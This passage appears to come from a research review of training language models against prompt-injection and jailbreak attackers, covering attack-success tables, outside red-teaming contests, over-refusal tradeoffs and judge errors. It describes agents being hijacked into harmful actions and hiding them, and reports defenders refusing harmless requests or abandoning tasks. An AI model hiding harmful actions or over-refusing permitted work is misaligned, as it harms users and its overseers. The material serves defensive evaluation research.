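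| Defender and training (%) | Attack success, RL-Hammer data | Attack success, PISmith data | Clean tasks finished, RL-Hammer data | Clean tasks finished, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 49.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |

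The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, at 19 broken tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Still, PISmith's extra attacks brought no consistent benefit, probably because of mode collapse. Training encouraged both attackers to vary their wording, but they could do this by rephrasing a trick that already worked.

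PIPETTE rewards attackers for finding new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the defender, and a program reduces these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Each later successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − E, where E measures, from 0 to 1, how well the known strategies explain it. A reworded version of a known attack has an E near 1, so it earns almost no bonus.

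Defenders that stop nearly all fixed attacks can still fail against persistent attackers. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two PIPETTE defenders, while attackers with around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The tasks were a hard test because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all of them. PIPETTE also teaches the defender to check whether each action serves the user's request, so its robustness may not come only from more varied attacks.

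### Outside tests of commercial models

GPT-5.6 has faced attackers that OpenAI didn't build. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost to get four commercial models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. This is encouraging, since GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks. But FAR.AI tested each company's safeguards as a whole, and GPT-Red had concentrated on prompt injections, so other protections may explain much of the result.

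Outside testers have also evaluated newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, will succeed, and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. At 2.9%, an attacker making 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. In a contest Gray Swan ran later in November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

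Contests like these go out of date more slowly than a fixed test set because participants can invent attacks for each new model. Gray Swan repeated its injection contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a new version for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes. But like the first contest, these later ones compare finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of training against a learned attacker.

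### Robust, or just unhelpful?

A defender can also score well by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Both kinds of request concern the same type of harm, so a model can't do well by refusing every question about, say, computer security. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers especially serious harms.

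The DAT study shows this tradeoff. Llama's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, and Qwen's from 74.8% to 46.4%. The researchers also varied the training settings to trade robustness against helpfulness. When the DAT-trained Llama answered almost as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was only about as robust to the diffusion attack as models trained with earlier methods, against which the attack still succeeded on most goals. DAT was more robust than those methods at equal helpfulness, but its 32% failure rate depended on refusing more prompts.

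Agents can over-refuse by abandoning the task, which also makes them hard to hijack. In the PIPETTE study, imitation seemed to protect Llama better than reinforcement learning did, but the share of clean tasks it finished fell from 40.2% before training to about 16%. More robust agents don't always finish fewer tasks. PIPETTE's own Qwen3-4B defender finished 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than the untrained model's 61.86%. A test can avoid rewarding agents that quit by giving credit only when an agent both resists the attack and finishes the task, as GPT-Red's rewards do.

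### When the judge is wrong

An automatic judge can mistake a harmless response for a harmful one, and the chance of at least one such mistake grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts without getting any harmful help still has a 63% chance of being counted as successful.

The DAT study counts an attack as successful if any of about 1,000 attempts gets a harmful response, meaning one that its only judge scores above 0.5. False alarms seem to have been uncommon, at least on plain refusals. The judge flagged none of the responses from DAT's Llama to 1,000 scrambled versions of each of 100 requests. It could still make mistakes on vague or partial answers. The same judge selected DAT's training prompts, so the defender may have learned to avoid what this judge scores as harmful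 rather than everything a person would consider harmful.

The injection contest had a firmer basis for most of its decisions. A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored how well the final reply hid it, on a scale from 0 to 10. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test, so the 8.5% headline rate understates how often an attack would have done damage.

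Some successes may also have gone uncounted, because participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judgment and the organisers counted the rest as failures. Of the submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for scoring errors. That removes false alarms, but finding harmful responses that a judge missed would also require checking a sample of the attacks scored as failures.

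### What a convincing test would include

Researchers could test whether a learning attacker helps by training identical copies of one model, one against an attacker that learns and another against a frozen attacker or a fixed collection of attacks. Each copy should get the same total computing power, including what is used to produce the attacks. Hu and colleagues matched the number of training updates, but DAT also had to generate and screen about 100,000 prompts, and its Qwen version used twice as many steps to find each shift as the version without diffusion prompts.

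Someone else should then build the test attacker and withhold it until training is over. The attacker should use a different prompt generator and judge from those used in training, and its test items should stay private, as Gray Swan's do.

An evaluation also needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets per task, which model writes the attacks, and how much they cost. Success rates after 1, 25 and 250 attempts would be more useful than a single average. The persistent attackers in the PIPETTE study had about 250 attempts, but a model with only 4 billion parameters wrote their injections. A stronger model might have broken more tasks.

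Both defenders should face the same harmless tasks, including some that look suspicious. The comparison is fairest at settings where both complete about the same number of these tasks. People should regrade a sample of the judge's decisions, both positive and negative.

Finally, the test needs enough tasks. With 40, a single task changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. If each defender faces its own set of tasks, researchers need about 430 tasks per defender for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.
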